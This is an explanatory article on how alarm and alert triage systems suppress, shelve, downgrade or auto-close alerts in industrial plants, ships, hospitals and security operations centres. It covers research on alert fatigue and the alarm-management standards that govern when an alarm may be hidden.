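# Automated suppression and reclassification of alerts under human supervision

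## What does it mean to suppress, downgrade or close an alert?

An alert is a signal that a condition may need a person's response. Industrial plants and hospitals mostly call it an alarm, while security teams and makers of prescribing software call it an alert. The operator is the person who receives the signal and is responsible for what happens next, such as a control-room operator, nurse, pilot or security analyst. Large installations produce more alerts than operators can examine, so their owners use a triage system, which is software that determines which alerts reach a person, in what order and with what label.

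During the first few minutes of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, more than 100 alarms came on in the control room, and the operators had trouble telling the significant ones from the rest. According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000), the industry then improved its conventional alarm panels, but operators still found them hard to use during serious disturbances, and designers turned to software that removes alarms irrelevant to the plant's current state.

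### The path of an alert

In a chemical plant, for example, a sensor measures the level of liquid in a storage tank, and the control system compares each reading with a setpoint, the limit beyond which someone ought to know. When the level passes the setpoint, the alarm system logs the event and shows it on a screen or a lit panel, normally with a sound. The operator works out the cause and closes an inlet valve, the level drops, and the alarm clears. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard for plant alarms, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), includes a diagram of the same path, from the process through the sensors, control and safety systems, alarm system and screen to the operator.

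Triage happens after the comparison and before an alarm reaches the screen. If the tank is empty because nobody is using it, a low level is expected, and logic in the alarm system can withhold the low-level alarm.

The operator also has limited time to act. The OPC Foundation's *4.8 Alarms*, part of an industry specification for how plant software exchanges data, gives a timeline for a typical alarm. If nobody acts for long enough, the process crosses a further threshold and the consequences begin, which here means the tank overflows. An alarm that the operator reads after that point has failed, even though the system delivered it.

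On a company network, the detectors are programs. Microsoft's Defender XDR portal collects alerts from separate products that monitor laptops and servers ("endpoints"), email, user accounts, cloud applications and the movement of sensitive data. If an employee's laptop starts a program that the endpoint detector associates with password theft, the detector raises an alert with a severity. The portal may group that alert with related ones into a single case, called an "incident". Automation rules in Sentinel, another Microsoft security product, can then tag the incident, assign it to an analyst, escalate it or close it, according to Microsoft's guide to the rules. If the incident is still open, an analyst judges whether the attack is real and, if so, cuts the laptop off from the network.

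Silencing an alarm stops its sound, and acknowledging it records that the operator has noticed it. Neither action suppresses the alarm, which stays on display.

### Six ways to keep an alert from a person

The table gives the usual arrangement for each method. Products vary, most of all in the last column.

| Method | Who or what decides | Does it end by itself? | Can the operator still find the alert? |
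|---|---|---|---|
| Shelving | The operator | Normally yes, when a timer runs out or the condition clears | Usually, in a list of shelved alarms |
| Suppression by design | Logic that engineers wrote in advance | Yes, when the circumstance behind it ends | Usually, on a separate display |
| Out of service | Maintenance staff, under an administrative procedure | No, someone has to return the alarm to service | Usually, on a separate display |
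| Downgrading | A rule or a trained model | Seldom | Yes, in a lower-priority list or through a search |
| Grouping | Software that links related alerts | Seldom | Yes, by opening the group |
| Auto-closing | A rule or a model's verdict of "benign" | No, unless a later check reopens the alert | Usually, among the closed alerts |

The plant terms at the top of the table are better defined than the others. In the OPC Foundation's model, operators shelve alarms, automatic systems suppress them, and maintenance personnel take them out of service. The IEC also publishes the model as an international standard, *OPC unified architecture* (2026), which it designed to agree with its plant-alarm standard.

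An operator shelves an alarm that has become a nuisance. Timed shelving lasts for a period the operator chooses. An alarm that goes off more than ten times in a minute might be shelved for a few minutes, and it stays shelved however often the condition comes and goes in that time. One-shot shelving lasts until the condition returns to normal. Engineers can set a maximum time for both, but the OPC model makes this optional. Without a maximum, one-shot shelving can last as long as the condition does. Alarm-management standards add further conditions on shelving.

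Suppression by design needs no action from the operator at the time, as with the unused tank. It can also rely on cause and effect. When a pump trips, for example, the system announces "pump trip" and withholds the "low flow" alarm that results from it. In the OPC model, an engineer can set this up with a suppression group, a set of alarms that suppresses other alarms when any of its members is active. An alarm stays suppressed until every group that suppresses it is inactive.

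An alarm goes out of service, for example, when a technician removes its instrument for repair. This state has no timer in the OPC model, so a forgotten alarm can stay out of service long after the instrument is back.

When an alarm is shelved, suppressed or out of service, the software still registers when its condition comes and goes, but the display typically does not show it. The system does not process a disabled alarm at all, and the operator has nothing to look up afterwards. Under the current OPC specification, if the alarm software restarts and cannot tell whether an alarm was in one of those first three states, it must treat the alarm as being in none of them. This default allows some extra nuisance alarms to avoid hiding an active alarm by accident.

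Downgrading makes an alert's priority, category or verdict less urgent. Grouping leaves these unchanged and puts the alert inside a larger item. For example, when one vibration sensor in a turbine goes off, usually all of them do, and the OPC model lets a system flag the first alert, which is the one the operator needs. The risk of grouping is that an analyst who explains an incident from its leading alert may never open an alert in the group that had a different cause.

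Auto-closing an alert ends its handling without human review. In Sentinel, an administrator can write an exception for something such as known administrative activity, and a rule then closes every matching incident. These rules expire after 24 hours by default, partly because, according to Microsoft, expiry "reduces the chance of false negative errors". Incidents that a rule has already closed stay closed after it expires. In early 2026, Microsoft introduced rules with a different safeguard for 12 types of low-severity email alert. According to Neowin's *Microsoft Defender XDR now automatically tunes low-severity alerts*, an automated investigation can run in the background on selected alerts, and the system reopens an alert as "New" if the investigation finds a threat that needs a person. Because this second check is also automated, no person is alerted to an attack that both checks miss.

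### Filtering, suppression and prioritisation

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission distinguishes between which alerts the software picks out as unimportant ("processing") and what the software then does with them ("availability"). The Commission divides availability into three treatments.

- **Filtering** eliminates the alerts, and the operator cannot get at them.
- **Suppression** leaves them off the main display, but the operator can call them up on request.
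- **Prioritisation** presents every alert, ranked so that its importance is plain.

When a rule identifies a "low flow" alarm as merely a consequence of a pump trip, the designer can use that same rule to discard the alarm, move it to a secondary screen, or show it in a colour that means "minor".

Each choice has a drawback. Filtering removes the distraction completely, but the designer has to be certain that the rule works in every plant condition, including those nobody foresaw. It may also remove information that operators use for something else, such as confirming that an event happened. Suppression keeps the information, but an operator has to retrieve it in the middle of a disturbance. Designers also cannot anticipate every disturbance, so some of the information they suppress will matter to operators. Prioritisation hides nothing, but operators have to pick out the red entries from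 the rest themselves.

These are the Commission's own definitions, and it warned that the literature often uses "filtering" and "suppression" interchangeably. Usage still varies. The OPC Foundation describes shelving as a "filtering model", although a shelved alarm remains retrievable. Its glossary also notes that the IEC's plant-alarm standard replaced the older word "disable" with "out of service", while the OPC Foundation's own model treats the two as different states. Security products use the terms even more loosely. A help page from the security company Armor explains how to write "suppression rules" for Microsoft's endpoint product. Such a rule can either resolve an alert automatically, which leaves it visible in the resolved part of the queue, or hide it, which removes it from the entire system. Hiding an alert is filtering in the Commission's terms, but both options appear under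 one menu heading. In its broad sense, suppression means keeping the system from announcing an alert whose condition is met, which includes filtering. Anyone comparing products or studies therefore has to check in each case whether the operator could still have found the alert.

### When a downgrade amounts to suppression

Prioritisation hides nothing in principle, but an alert at the bottom of the list is useful only if someone reads that far. In the Commission's simulator experiment, operators reported that the low-priority list often held little of use, and that they tended to stop scrolling through alarm lists when the workload rose. This was sensible given what the list contained, but the same habit would make them miss the rare entry that did matter.

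Relabelling an alert can suppress it for some teams but not others. Data loss prevention software raises alerts when sensitive information may be leaving an organisation. Microsoft (2026) announced that from 12 October a built-in rule in Defender XDR would, by default, reclassify these alerts as "behaviors". This removes them from the Defender incident queue, but analysts can still search for the records with a hunting tool and see the alerts in Purview, the company's data-protection portal. The change makes little difference to a team that watches Purview every day, but it suppresses a whole category of alert for a team that works only from the Defender queue, unless an administrator has seen the notice and switched the rule off. Microsoft advised organisations that rely on the queue to do so. Programs that fetch these alerts automatically also have to query a different interface.

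*New built in alert tuning rules for Microsoft Defender for Endpoint*, itelio's copy of another Microsoft notice, describes six rules, some of which do the same to low-priority endpoint alerts. So readers can learn little from the new label alone about how much the system has hidden. The important question is whether someone reads the alert in its new location in time to deal with the underlying problem. A weekly review is soon enough to catch a misfiled document, but too late to stop a filling tank from overflowing.

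### Which errors the supervisor sees

A false alarm is an alert with no real problem behind it. One common cause is a setpoint so close to the normal operating value that ordinary fluctuation triggers the alarm. A nuisance alert is any alert that calls for no action, whether it is false or accurate but unimportant. A false dismissal, the opposite of a false alarm, occurs when the triage system hides or closes an alert about a real problem, or downgrades it so far that nobody examines it in time. A problem that the sensor never detects is not a false dismissal, because there is no alert to dismiss. Prevalence is the share of alerts in a stream that point to a real problem.

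In an invented example, a company's detectors raise 1,000 alerts in a week, and ten of them come from real attacks, a prevalence of 1 per cent. The triage system closes 900 alerts and passes 100 to the analysts, including eight of the ten attacks. The analysts remember the other 92 alerts, all false alarms, because each one took time to investigate. But prevalence in their queue is 8 per cent, eight times what it was in the raw stream, so the triage system looks like a good purchase.

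The system wrongly closed the other two attacks, which make up about 0.2 per cent of the 900 alerts it closed and a fifth of all the attacks that week. The analysts can't work out either figure from their own queue, because they would see eight attacks there whether the week had eight or ten.

False dismissals are harder for a supervisor to detect than false alarms. An analyst who opens a false alarm finds nothing and recognizes the error, but a false dismissal goes unnoticed unless someone reviews the closed alerts or the damage shows up elsewhere, perhaps months later. Complaints about the 92 false alarms arrive every week, while nobody complains about the two false dismissals, so a supervisor who tunes the system in response to complaints will make it close more alerts.

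## Why do people stop responding to alerts?

The 92 false alarms in that weekly queue take up the analysts' time and may also make them slower to take the eight real attacks seriously. Alert fatigue is a decline in how much people attend or respond to alerts after receiving many of them, especially uninformative ones. Triage systems are often installed to reduce it, but researchers disagree about what causes it, and the cause determines which alerts a system should hide.

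### Overload, desensitisation and discounting

The overload explanation is that operators don't have enough time and attention for every alert. An operator who has ten alerts to read and time for four will skip or skim the other six, and some of those may matter.

Desensitisation is the weakening of a response through repetition. A nurse who hears the same tone every day for a year may react to it less than in the first week, even if every alert was correct and the ward is quiet.

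People may also learn how often an alert is worth acting on, and respond less when it rarely is. This can be rational. Checking an alert is worthwhile when the chance that it is real, multiplied by the harm a check would prevent, outweighs the effort of checking. For example, it is worth walking down the corridor to check a one-in-a-hundred chance of fire, but not the same chance of an empty printer tray.

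Psychologists use the term "probability matching" for the habit of responding to alerts about as often as they turn out to be real. If one alert in ten is real and they all look alike, someone who answers one in ten will miss about nine-tenths of the real ones. It would be better to answer all of them or none, depending on the stakes.

The explanations lead to different predictions about the response rate:

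| Change | Overload | Desensitisation | Discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| More alerts arrive per hour, and the same share are real | Falls | Falls gradually | Stays the same |
| An accurate alert remains in use for a year at a steady volume | Stays the same | Falls | Stays the same |
| The system hides half the alerts at random | Rises | Rises gradually | Stays the same |
| The system hides only false alerts | Rises | Rises gradually | Rises once people notice the improvement |

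If the problem is overload, the system should show fewer alerts at busy moments, even if that means withholding some accurate but minor ones. If it is desensitisation, the system should suppress repeats, retire old alerts or change how alerts look. If it is discounting, the system should remove false alerts. Hiding accurate ones would make discounting worse, because a larger share of the remaining alerts would be false.

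### A test in primary care

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, compared overload and desensitisation as explanations for alert fatigue, using the records of 112 family-practice clinicians (93 doctors and 19 nurse practitioners) in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, the clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted about a fifth of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

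Each additional reminder that clinicians received per visit was associated with a 30 per cent lower acceptance rate. For example, if a clinician who receives three reminders per visit accepts 20 per cent of them (0.6 per visit), one who receives four would accept 14 per cent (0.56 per visit). The fourth reminder would therefore not increase the number accepted.

About a quarter of the reminders were repeats, meaning the same clinician had already received the same reminder about the same patient that year. Acceptance was also 10 per cent lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats. The number of patients or visits per year made no difference, which suggests that crowding within a visit matters more than a long list of appointments.

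To look for desensitisation, the researchers followed six newly introduced reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one, the flu vaccination reminder, and they thought this was probably because patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere. This is weak evidence against desensitisation because six reminders is a small sample, and the clinicians were already receiving thousands of reminders a year, so they may have grown used to the format before the new ones appeared.

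The study could not separate overload from discounting. It covered more than a million alerts, so the researchers did not judge whether each one was useful and instead counted repeats as a proxy for uninformative alerts. A clinician who dismisses repeats may be short of attention, may have learned that repeats are seldom useful, or may be standing by an earlier decision. When clinicians had overridden a drug warning once, they overrode 99.9 per cent of its repeats for that patient, compared with 58.4 per cent when they had accepted it the first time.

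Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted more of their reminders, which fits poorly with the overload explanation. They suspected that a factor they had not measured, such as patients taking many medicines, was responsible. The earlier research they cite is also divided. When a children's hospital retired irrelevant drug-interaction alerts, its pharmacists' override rate fell from 93 to 86 per cent, but all three explanations predict this kind of improvement. An influential systematic review found no relationship between the number of alerts and the percentage overridden.

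### Does the response fade with time?

Other studies offer more support for desensitisation. In 2012, Embi and Leonard studied alerts that invited doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial. The doctors' response rate fell from about 50 to about 35 per cent over 36 weeks.

*Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020) examined 2.7 million drug alerts shown to 993 doctors at a Seoul hospital over 18 months. The alerts appeared as text beneath the prescription, so doctors could carry on without dismissing them. Overrides began to increase at month 12, and the average doctor's override rate was 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve. Desensitisation could explain this, but so could overload, because the number of alerts rose at about the same time and the doctors who received the most alerts had the largest increases in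 override rate.

*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) shows no such decline for a more specific alert, which warns about giving certain painkillers to patients whose genes affect how the body breaks them down. Prescribers accepted 63 per cent of 2,361 alerts, and the yearly figure stayed between 60 and 66 per cent from 2020 to 2024. Repetition alone evidently does not always reduce acceptance, although individual prescribers may have seen this alert too rarely to tire of it.

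Interviews suggest that alert fatigue can decrease with experience, although it should increase if repetition is the main cause. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 junior doctors in Australia. Some described becoming desensitised, with alerts making them anxious at first and the anxiety then fading. One said that people who became careful after a mistake later slipped back into clicking through. But the more senior participants reported less fatigue than when they had started, because they now needed less effort to choose the right response.

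Intensive-care nurses gave a similar account in *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* (2025). New nurses often lacked the knowledge to keep up with the alarms. Experience helped nurses cope, but they became overloaded when they had too little support. Training or an extra colleague might help these nurses as much as suppressing alarms would.

### Alarms at sea

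Alarms on ships are numerous, constantly repeated and often of little use. Lloyd's Register's *Effective alarm management in the maritime industry* (2026) draws on more than 40 million alarm-related events from 11 ships. Lloyd's Register certifies ships and sells advice on alarm management, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

MarineLink's *Research Shows Alarm Overload is Undermining Safety at Sea* (2026) reports that fewer than half the ships studied stayed below 30 alarms an hour, a benchmark borrowed from other industries. Some cruise ships averaged up to 2,600 alarms a day, and the highest peak was 4,691 in ten minutes. Schliemann-Haug, Hemmingsen and Kloch (2025) deliberately chose ships with strong safety performance for *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry*, so the wider fleet may be worse.

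The alarms also disturb sleep. Five of the ships can run their machinery spaces unattended so engineers can rest at night. Alarms interrupted an average of 63 per cent of rest periods between 10 pm and 6 am. Three of these ships had alarms on more than 80 per cent of nights, and the other two on fewer than 40 per cent. A tired engineer has less attention to spare the next day, even if that day's alarm count is normal.

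Ship crews seemed not to register many of their alarms. Researchers on the bridge counted 163 alarms in under three hours during a night passage through the Strait of Gibraltar, while the officers estimated 50 to 70. Engineers on one large cruise ship estimated 22 alarms an hour, but the average was 105 (Lloyd's Register, *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue*, 2025).

Engineers told Lloyd's Register that they commonly silenced alarms without acknowledging them. On these ships, an alarm silenced this way could not sound again, even if the situation became serious, according to The Maritime Executive's *LR* (2026). In effect, the crews were shelving alarms with no time limit. During one cruise-ship departure, a watchkeeper silenced 34 of the 42 alarms that researchers observed, judging them repetitive, irrelevant or illogical. The recorded total for that departure was 106 alarms.

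Some crews used cruder workarounds, such as physically bypassing alarm circuits. The captain of a large cruise ship wrote that taping over the buzzer had been about the only way to reduce the noise in the past. When the ship arrived in port, its navigation system announced "Out of Route Corridor" every 10 to 15 seconds on 12 unsynchronized displays. The captain feared that the bridge team would miss an important alarm.

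Discounting is a plausible explanation for much of this behaviour on an ordinary day, since crews considered fewer than 10 per cent of the alarms worth acting on. During a serious fault, the main problem is overload. In a questionnaire, 38 per cent of engine-room officers said that in such situations they always had to accept alarms without time to read them. One bridge officer told the researchers, "You have to decide between the alarm list and keeping the ship safe." On one ship, where the system accepts only one acknowledgement at a time, two engineers had to stop all other work to quiet the noise.

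Lloyd's Register recommends starting with the alarms that go off most often. The ten most frequent alarms made up 39 per cent of a ship's total on average, ranging from 12 to 90 per cent. In a trial on a cruise ship, a researcher and the crew fixed six of the top ten in a week, and the owner later dealt with the other four. MarineLink reports that this cut the total by almost half over six months. Schliemann-Haug and colleagues estimated the saving from how often those ten alarms had gone off in the past, assuming that none of them returns.

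Most of the causes were physical faults or poor setup. For example, two valves in the steam plant were installed backwards, which made their controllers work in reverse and set off temperature alarms. A rule that hid those alarms would have made the engine room quieter without fixing the valves. Lloyd's Register also wants owners to measure alarm performance throughout a ship's life, designers to allow for human limits, and regulators to set consistent, enforceable standards.

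### When the alert is accurate but nothing is wrong

Security centres can receive far more alerts than ships do. For *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), Yang, Chen and colleagues collected 115 million network alerts from one centre over four years, or nearly 80,000 a day. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and then interviewed 21 people from seven centres. Fourteen of the 20 surveyed agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming.

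The 99 per cent in the title is one lead analyst's estimate. The analysts interviewed used "false positive" both for detector errors and for alarms where the detector had correctly matched its rule to legitimate activity, which one of them called a "benign trigger". In their experience, the second kind was more common. For example, one centre's customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to delete data, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack.

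The distinction affects what a triage system should do. A better detector can reduce genuine detection errors, but handling a benign trigger requires knowledge of the particular business. An administrator can write an exception for the furniture sales, but if it is too broad, it will also hide a real attack that uses the same words. This is why the centre could not simply switch the rule off.

Analysts do not always respond less when most alerts are false or benign. Those who monitor other companies' networks told Alahmadi and colleagues that they forward a great many doubtful alarms to their customers because they fear fines or looking incompetent. The customers then have to sort through the extra alarms. The analysts' behavior fits the version of discounting in which people weigh the stakes, but fits simple probability matching poorly.

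Managers helped to recruit the interviewees, so the sample was not random. An earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues found that analysts did not regard false positives as a significant problem. Part of the disagreement may come from how analysts define "false positive". An analyst who sees benign triggers as the tool working correctly may report few false positives, even while spending most of the day closing harmless alerts.

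### When an override is correct

Override rates are the usual evidence for alert fatigue in medicine. A clinician overrides an alert by going ahead without doing what it recommends. Ancker and colleagues cite a range of 49 to 96 per cent from earlier research. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma, 2026), a review of research up to March 2024, reports rates consistently above 90 per cent for drug-interaction alerts. The figures depend partly on definitions. In the Seoul study, which found an overall rate of 62 per cent, an override meant leaving the prescription unchanged, while in New York clinicians accepted a reminder by clicking a button or opening the suggested orders.

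A high override rate does not necessarily mean that staff are fatigued, because many overrides are correct. For example, some alerts go to the wrong person. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes a prompt meant for staff admitting a patient to hospital that also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the patient's record. The right response for that clinician, fatigued or not, was to dismiss it.

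Other overrides only postpone the decision. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), doctors overrode a blood-pressure alert for kidney patients 742 times out of 1,243. In 88 per cent of those overrides, the doctor's stated reason was to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. A tired doctor might pick one of these reasons just to close the window, so it matters whether the promised action followed.

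The painkiller alert provides stronger evidence that prescribers were using judgement. They overrode it 60 per cent of the time when the patient had taken such drugs before, but only about 4 per cent otherwise. People who were clicking without reading would not produce a gap that large. The gap does not prove the overrides were safe, since a patient who has taken a drug without trouble may still be at risk from it.

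How quickly people dismiss alerts is a poor guide to whether they are fatigued or find the alerts useful. Some of the doctors whom Newton and colleagues interviewed recognised alerts from a title or colour and dismissed them almost at once, without feeling fatigued, yet still found some of them useful as a nudge. The reasons people give are also a limited guide to how well they judge alerts. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security centre real alarms from their own workplace. The employees judged 83 per cent of the cases correctly but could hardly ever give a correct justification.

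An investigator has to know which alerts deserved a response to tell fatigue from good judgement. Suppose two clinics each receive 1,000 alerts, of which 50 matter, and each overrides 900, a rate of 90 per cent. The first clinic's 100 accepted alerts include 48 of the important ones, so it misses two. The second clinic accepts 100 at random, so it catches about five important alerts and misses about 45. Experts could find this difference by reviewing a sample of patient records without knowing what the clinician had decided.

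The investigator could then vary the number of other alerts that appear alongside an important one. Clinicians who use good judgement should accept the important alert whether it appears alone or with ten trivial ones. If they accept it less often when it appears with others, overload is a likely cause. Miller and colleagues came close to this test in a 2011 study, cited by Ancker and colleagues, in which experts reviewed overrides of interaction warnings for the blood thinner warfarin. The only factor Miller's team linked to inappropriate overrides was the number of non-critical alerts that arrived at the same time.

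## What do alarm standards require before an alarm may be hidden?

The standards for plant alarms grew out of accidents in which operators had more alarms than they could use. In 1979, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island noted that the plant had no system for suppressing unimportant signals. It reported a shift supervisor's testimony that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit in the control room, which made a new one easy to miss. The Commission suspected that the designers had concentrated on large pipe breaks, which leave operators little time to act, and had neglected slow accidents like this one.

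On 24 July 1994, an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. The control system showed a valve as open when it was shut, according to Process Engineering's *Luck helped mitigate Texaco fire*. When the operators realised something was wrong, they tried to send the excess fluid to the flare, which burns off surplus gas. The flare system could not take the load, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped when a corroded pipe failed. Rebuilding cost about £48 million.

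Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) concluded that the operators responded less effectively because there were too many alarms. Its report, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, also criticises screens that gave no overview of the process. The lessons in the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) *Milford Haven incident summary* include documenting the operator's response to each alarm and limiting the number of alarms to what one operator can monitor. Both ideas are now central to alarm management.

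### From a guide to two standards

The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) published EEMUA 191, a guide to alarm systems, in 1999. The International Society of Automation (ISA) issued a formal standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009. It treats alarm management as a life cycle that runs from a site's written policy on alarms (its "alarm philosophy") through design and daily operation to audits.

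The IEC adapted ISA-18.2 into IEC 62682 in 2014. ISA then based its 2016 revision on the IEC text, and the IEC drew on that revision for its second edition in 2022. The two standards therefore have much the same content. In the IEC's text, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation.

*Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (Plant & Works Engineering, 2024) reports that the fourth edition of EEMUA's guide, *Alarm Systems* (2024), uses terms that match the standards and adds material on remote sites. ISA planned to start the next revision of its standard in 2022, but the standards retailer Intertek Inform still listed the 2016 edition as current in May 2026. The IEC has committed to keeping its text unchanged until 2027.

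### Every alarm needs a response

ISA-18.2 defines an alarm as a signal of a malfunction or abnormal condition that requires a timely response from the operator. A signal that needs no response, or none soon, is not an alarm under the standard, even if it is accurate. ISA calls some of these notifications "alerts", a narrower meaning than the word has in security.

To apply the definition, a team goes through the proposed alarms one at a time, a process called rationalisation. In *I came across an interesting blog post the other day…*, the safety consultancy exida says the team documents each alarm's cause, the consequence of ignoring it, the corrective action and the time available. The team also chooses the setpoint and priority. EEMUA's guide includes methods that base priority on how severe the consequence is and how soon it would follow.

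For a high-temperature alarm on a water heater, the team might write that a stuck steam valve is the likely cause, that the heat would ruin the pump seals in about 20 minutes, and that the operator should close a hand valve. If nobody can name an action, the team should remove the alarm. Rationalisation is meant to establish, before an alarm sounds, whether it calls for action. On the ships Lloyd's Register studied, crews considered fewer than 10 per cent of alarms worth acting on.

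The record also helps anyone who later wants to hide the alarm. An operator who can see that the pump seals last 20 minutes knows not to shelve the alarm for an hour.

### One alarm, hidden in three ways

Alford, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2019), in *Applying alarm management*, give an example of suppression by design. A system holds purified water at 70°C, and every night it heats the water to 85°C to sanitise itself. The temperature alarms change with each step:

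| What the system is doing | Low-temperature alarm | High-temperature alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Suppressed | Suppressed |
| Warming up to 70°C | Suppressed | Suppressed |
| Holding at 70°C | Below 65°C | Above 75°C |
| Heating from 70 to 85°C | Below 65°C | Suppressed |
| Holding at 85°C | Below 80°C | Above 95°C |
| Cooling from 85 to 70°C | Below 65°C | Suppressed |

A reading of 80°C indicates a fault while the system is holding at 70°C, but it is normal while the system is heating to 85°C. Engineers write this logic in advance, so the operator does not need to do anything at night.

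The logic also raises the setpoint of the high-temperature alarm from 75 to 95°C, so a reading of 90°C during sanitising sets off no alarm. Because this alarm is not suppressed, a list of suppressed alarms would omit it and so would be an incomplete record of the alarms that the logic prevents. The IEC standard covers programmed changes to setpoints and other alarm settings as well as suppression.

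The table also has a possible gap. If the heater sticks on during the cooling step, the water heats up instead of cooling to 70°C, so the system stays in that step and the high-temperature alarm stays suppressed. Engineers could close the gap by limiting how long the cooling step may last or by adding an upper temperature limit that applies in every step. A reviewer has a fair chance of spotting the problem because the whole logic fits in a small table.

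Alford and colleagues advise engineers to use such methods only where ordinary alarm design is not enough, because the extra logic is complicated and takes time to build. A site that uses them must include them in its testing, training, change control, monitoring and audits. EEMUA's guide also has a section on who may authorise suppression and how to control it.

Shelving deals with problems the engineers did not plan for. Suppose a sensor cable comes loose while the water is steady at 70°C, and the high-temperature alarm goes on and off every few seconds. The operator can shelve the alarm. According to exida's *Alarm Shelving Relieve the Symptoms of Nuisance Alarms*, both standards now require control systems to offer this function.

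ISA-18.2's definition of shelving includes engineered controls that bring the alarm back, such as a timer, but the OPC Foundation's software model makes a time limit optional. The IEC standard requires a record of shelving and also covers alarm review at shift changes. Without that review, the incoming operator may assume the temperature is normal because its alarm is silent.

For example, the control-system product WinCC OA logs each shelving, suppression and out-of-service action with the user who took it, according to its *Alarm shelving and suppression* page. A dashboard counts the alarms in each state and updates every 30 seconds. If the main server fails, the backup keeps the same alarms hidden, according to *Alarm shelving restrictions and notes*. But anyone with permission to acknowledge alarms can also take all three kinds of action, so a site that wants only maintenance staff to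 take alarms out of service needs another way to enforce that.

The next morning, a technician removes the faulty sensor. The repair may take days, so the alarm goes out of service, which saves the operators from shelving it again every time the timer runs out. In the meantime, someone has to watch the water temperature by other means. The IEC standard sets requirements for taking an alarm out of service and for returning it. The return matters because no timer will bring the alarm back. The technician also has to check that the new sensor sets off the alarm at the right temperature.

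### Alarms that count as safeguards

The standards set stricter rules for some alarms, which they call highly managed alarms. The IEC has separate provisions for shelving them, taking them out of service, testing them and training operators to respond to them. EEMUA's guide discusses "protective layer" alarms in the same chapter. A plant's safety assessment includes these alarms among the plant's defences, alongside equipment such as relief valves and automatic shutdown systems.

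In an invented example of hiding such an alarm, a tank would overfill once every ten years if nothing intervened. Operators fail to respond to the high-level alarm one time in ten, and the automatic shutdown fails one time in a hundred. If the two failures are independent, a spill happens about once in 10,000 years. With the alarm hidden, a spill happens about once in 1,000 years, and operators in the control room see no sign that the risk is ten times higher.

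The operators' one-in-ten failure rate also depends on the rest of the alarm system. Nuisance alarms and alarm floods make human failures more likely, according to Chemical Engineering Progress' *Plug Holes in Swiss Cheese Model* (2017), and companies often blame operator error when the alarm design was at fault. Hiding the alarms that cause these problems can therefore make the operators a more reliable defence, but hiding the tank's own alarm removes that defence.

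*Lessons in alarm management for well operations* (2024), from the International Association of Oil & Gas Producers (IOGP), draws a more cautious lesson from Three Mile Island, that plant safety should not depend at all on an operator's response to an alarm. Many plants do rely partly on that response, which is a reason to protect the alarms that call for it from casual suppression.

The IEC standard also has a clause on monitoring for unauthorised suppression, which means hiding alarms outside the approved routes. The ship crews who taped over buzzers and bypassed alarm circuits did this, as did the drillers at the Pryor Trust gas well in Oklahoma, who switched off the entire alarm system before a blowout in 2018. IOGP notes that the system would have produced many non-critical alarms in the 14 hours before the blowout. A ban on switching it off would have left the drillers with the same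 useless alarms, so a site that finds unauthorised suppression has to fix the alarms as well as enforce the rule.

### How many alarms are too many?

The standards and EEMUA's guide also set targets for how a healthy alarm system behaves. The rates and the priority split below come from Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*

| Measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Average rate in normal operation | EEMUA: fewer than 1 alarm in ten minutes is the goal, 2 are manageable and 5 are probably too demanding. ISA: 1 to 2 |
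| Rate after an upset | EEMUA: fewer than 10 in the first ten minutes are manageable, and more than 20 are hard to cope with |
| Priorities | About 5 per cent high, 15 per cent medium and 80 per cent low |
| Stale alarms (on display for more than 24 hours) | ISA: fewer than 5 on any day |

Ten alarms in ten minutes is the usual threshold for an alarm flood. Chemical Engineering's *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates* argues that operators can keep up with this rate only briefly, and only if the alarms are simple. Rates in the hundreds, lasting for hours, are common.

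Stale alarms often come from broken equipment or from a setpoint that should change with the plant's operating state, according to Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021). The 52 lit alarms at Three Mile Island would be more than ten times ISA's target for stale alarms if they all stayed on for a day.

Many plants miss the targets. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) covers 37 operator consoles in refining and petrochemicals. About a third averaged fewer than one alarm in ten minutes, and another quarter averaged one to two. The maritime benchmark of 30 alarms an hour equals five in ten minutes, so a ship can meet it at a rate that EEMUA considers probably too demanding.

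David Strobhar, a human-factors engineer, told Automation World that EEMUA's targets were generally consensus estimates and that ISA had essentially reused them. The targets did not come from experiments, but the Center for Operator Performance paid Louisiana State University to test them, according to Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* (2010). Strobhar belongs to the center, a group of operating companies, equipment makers and academics.

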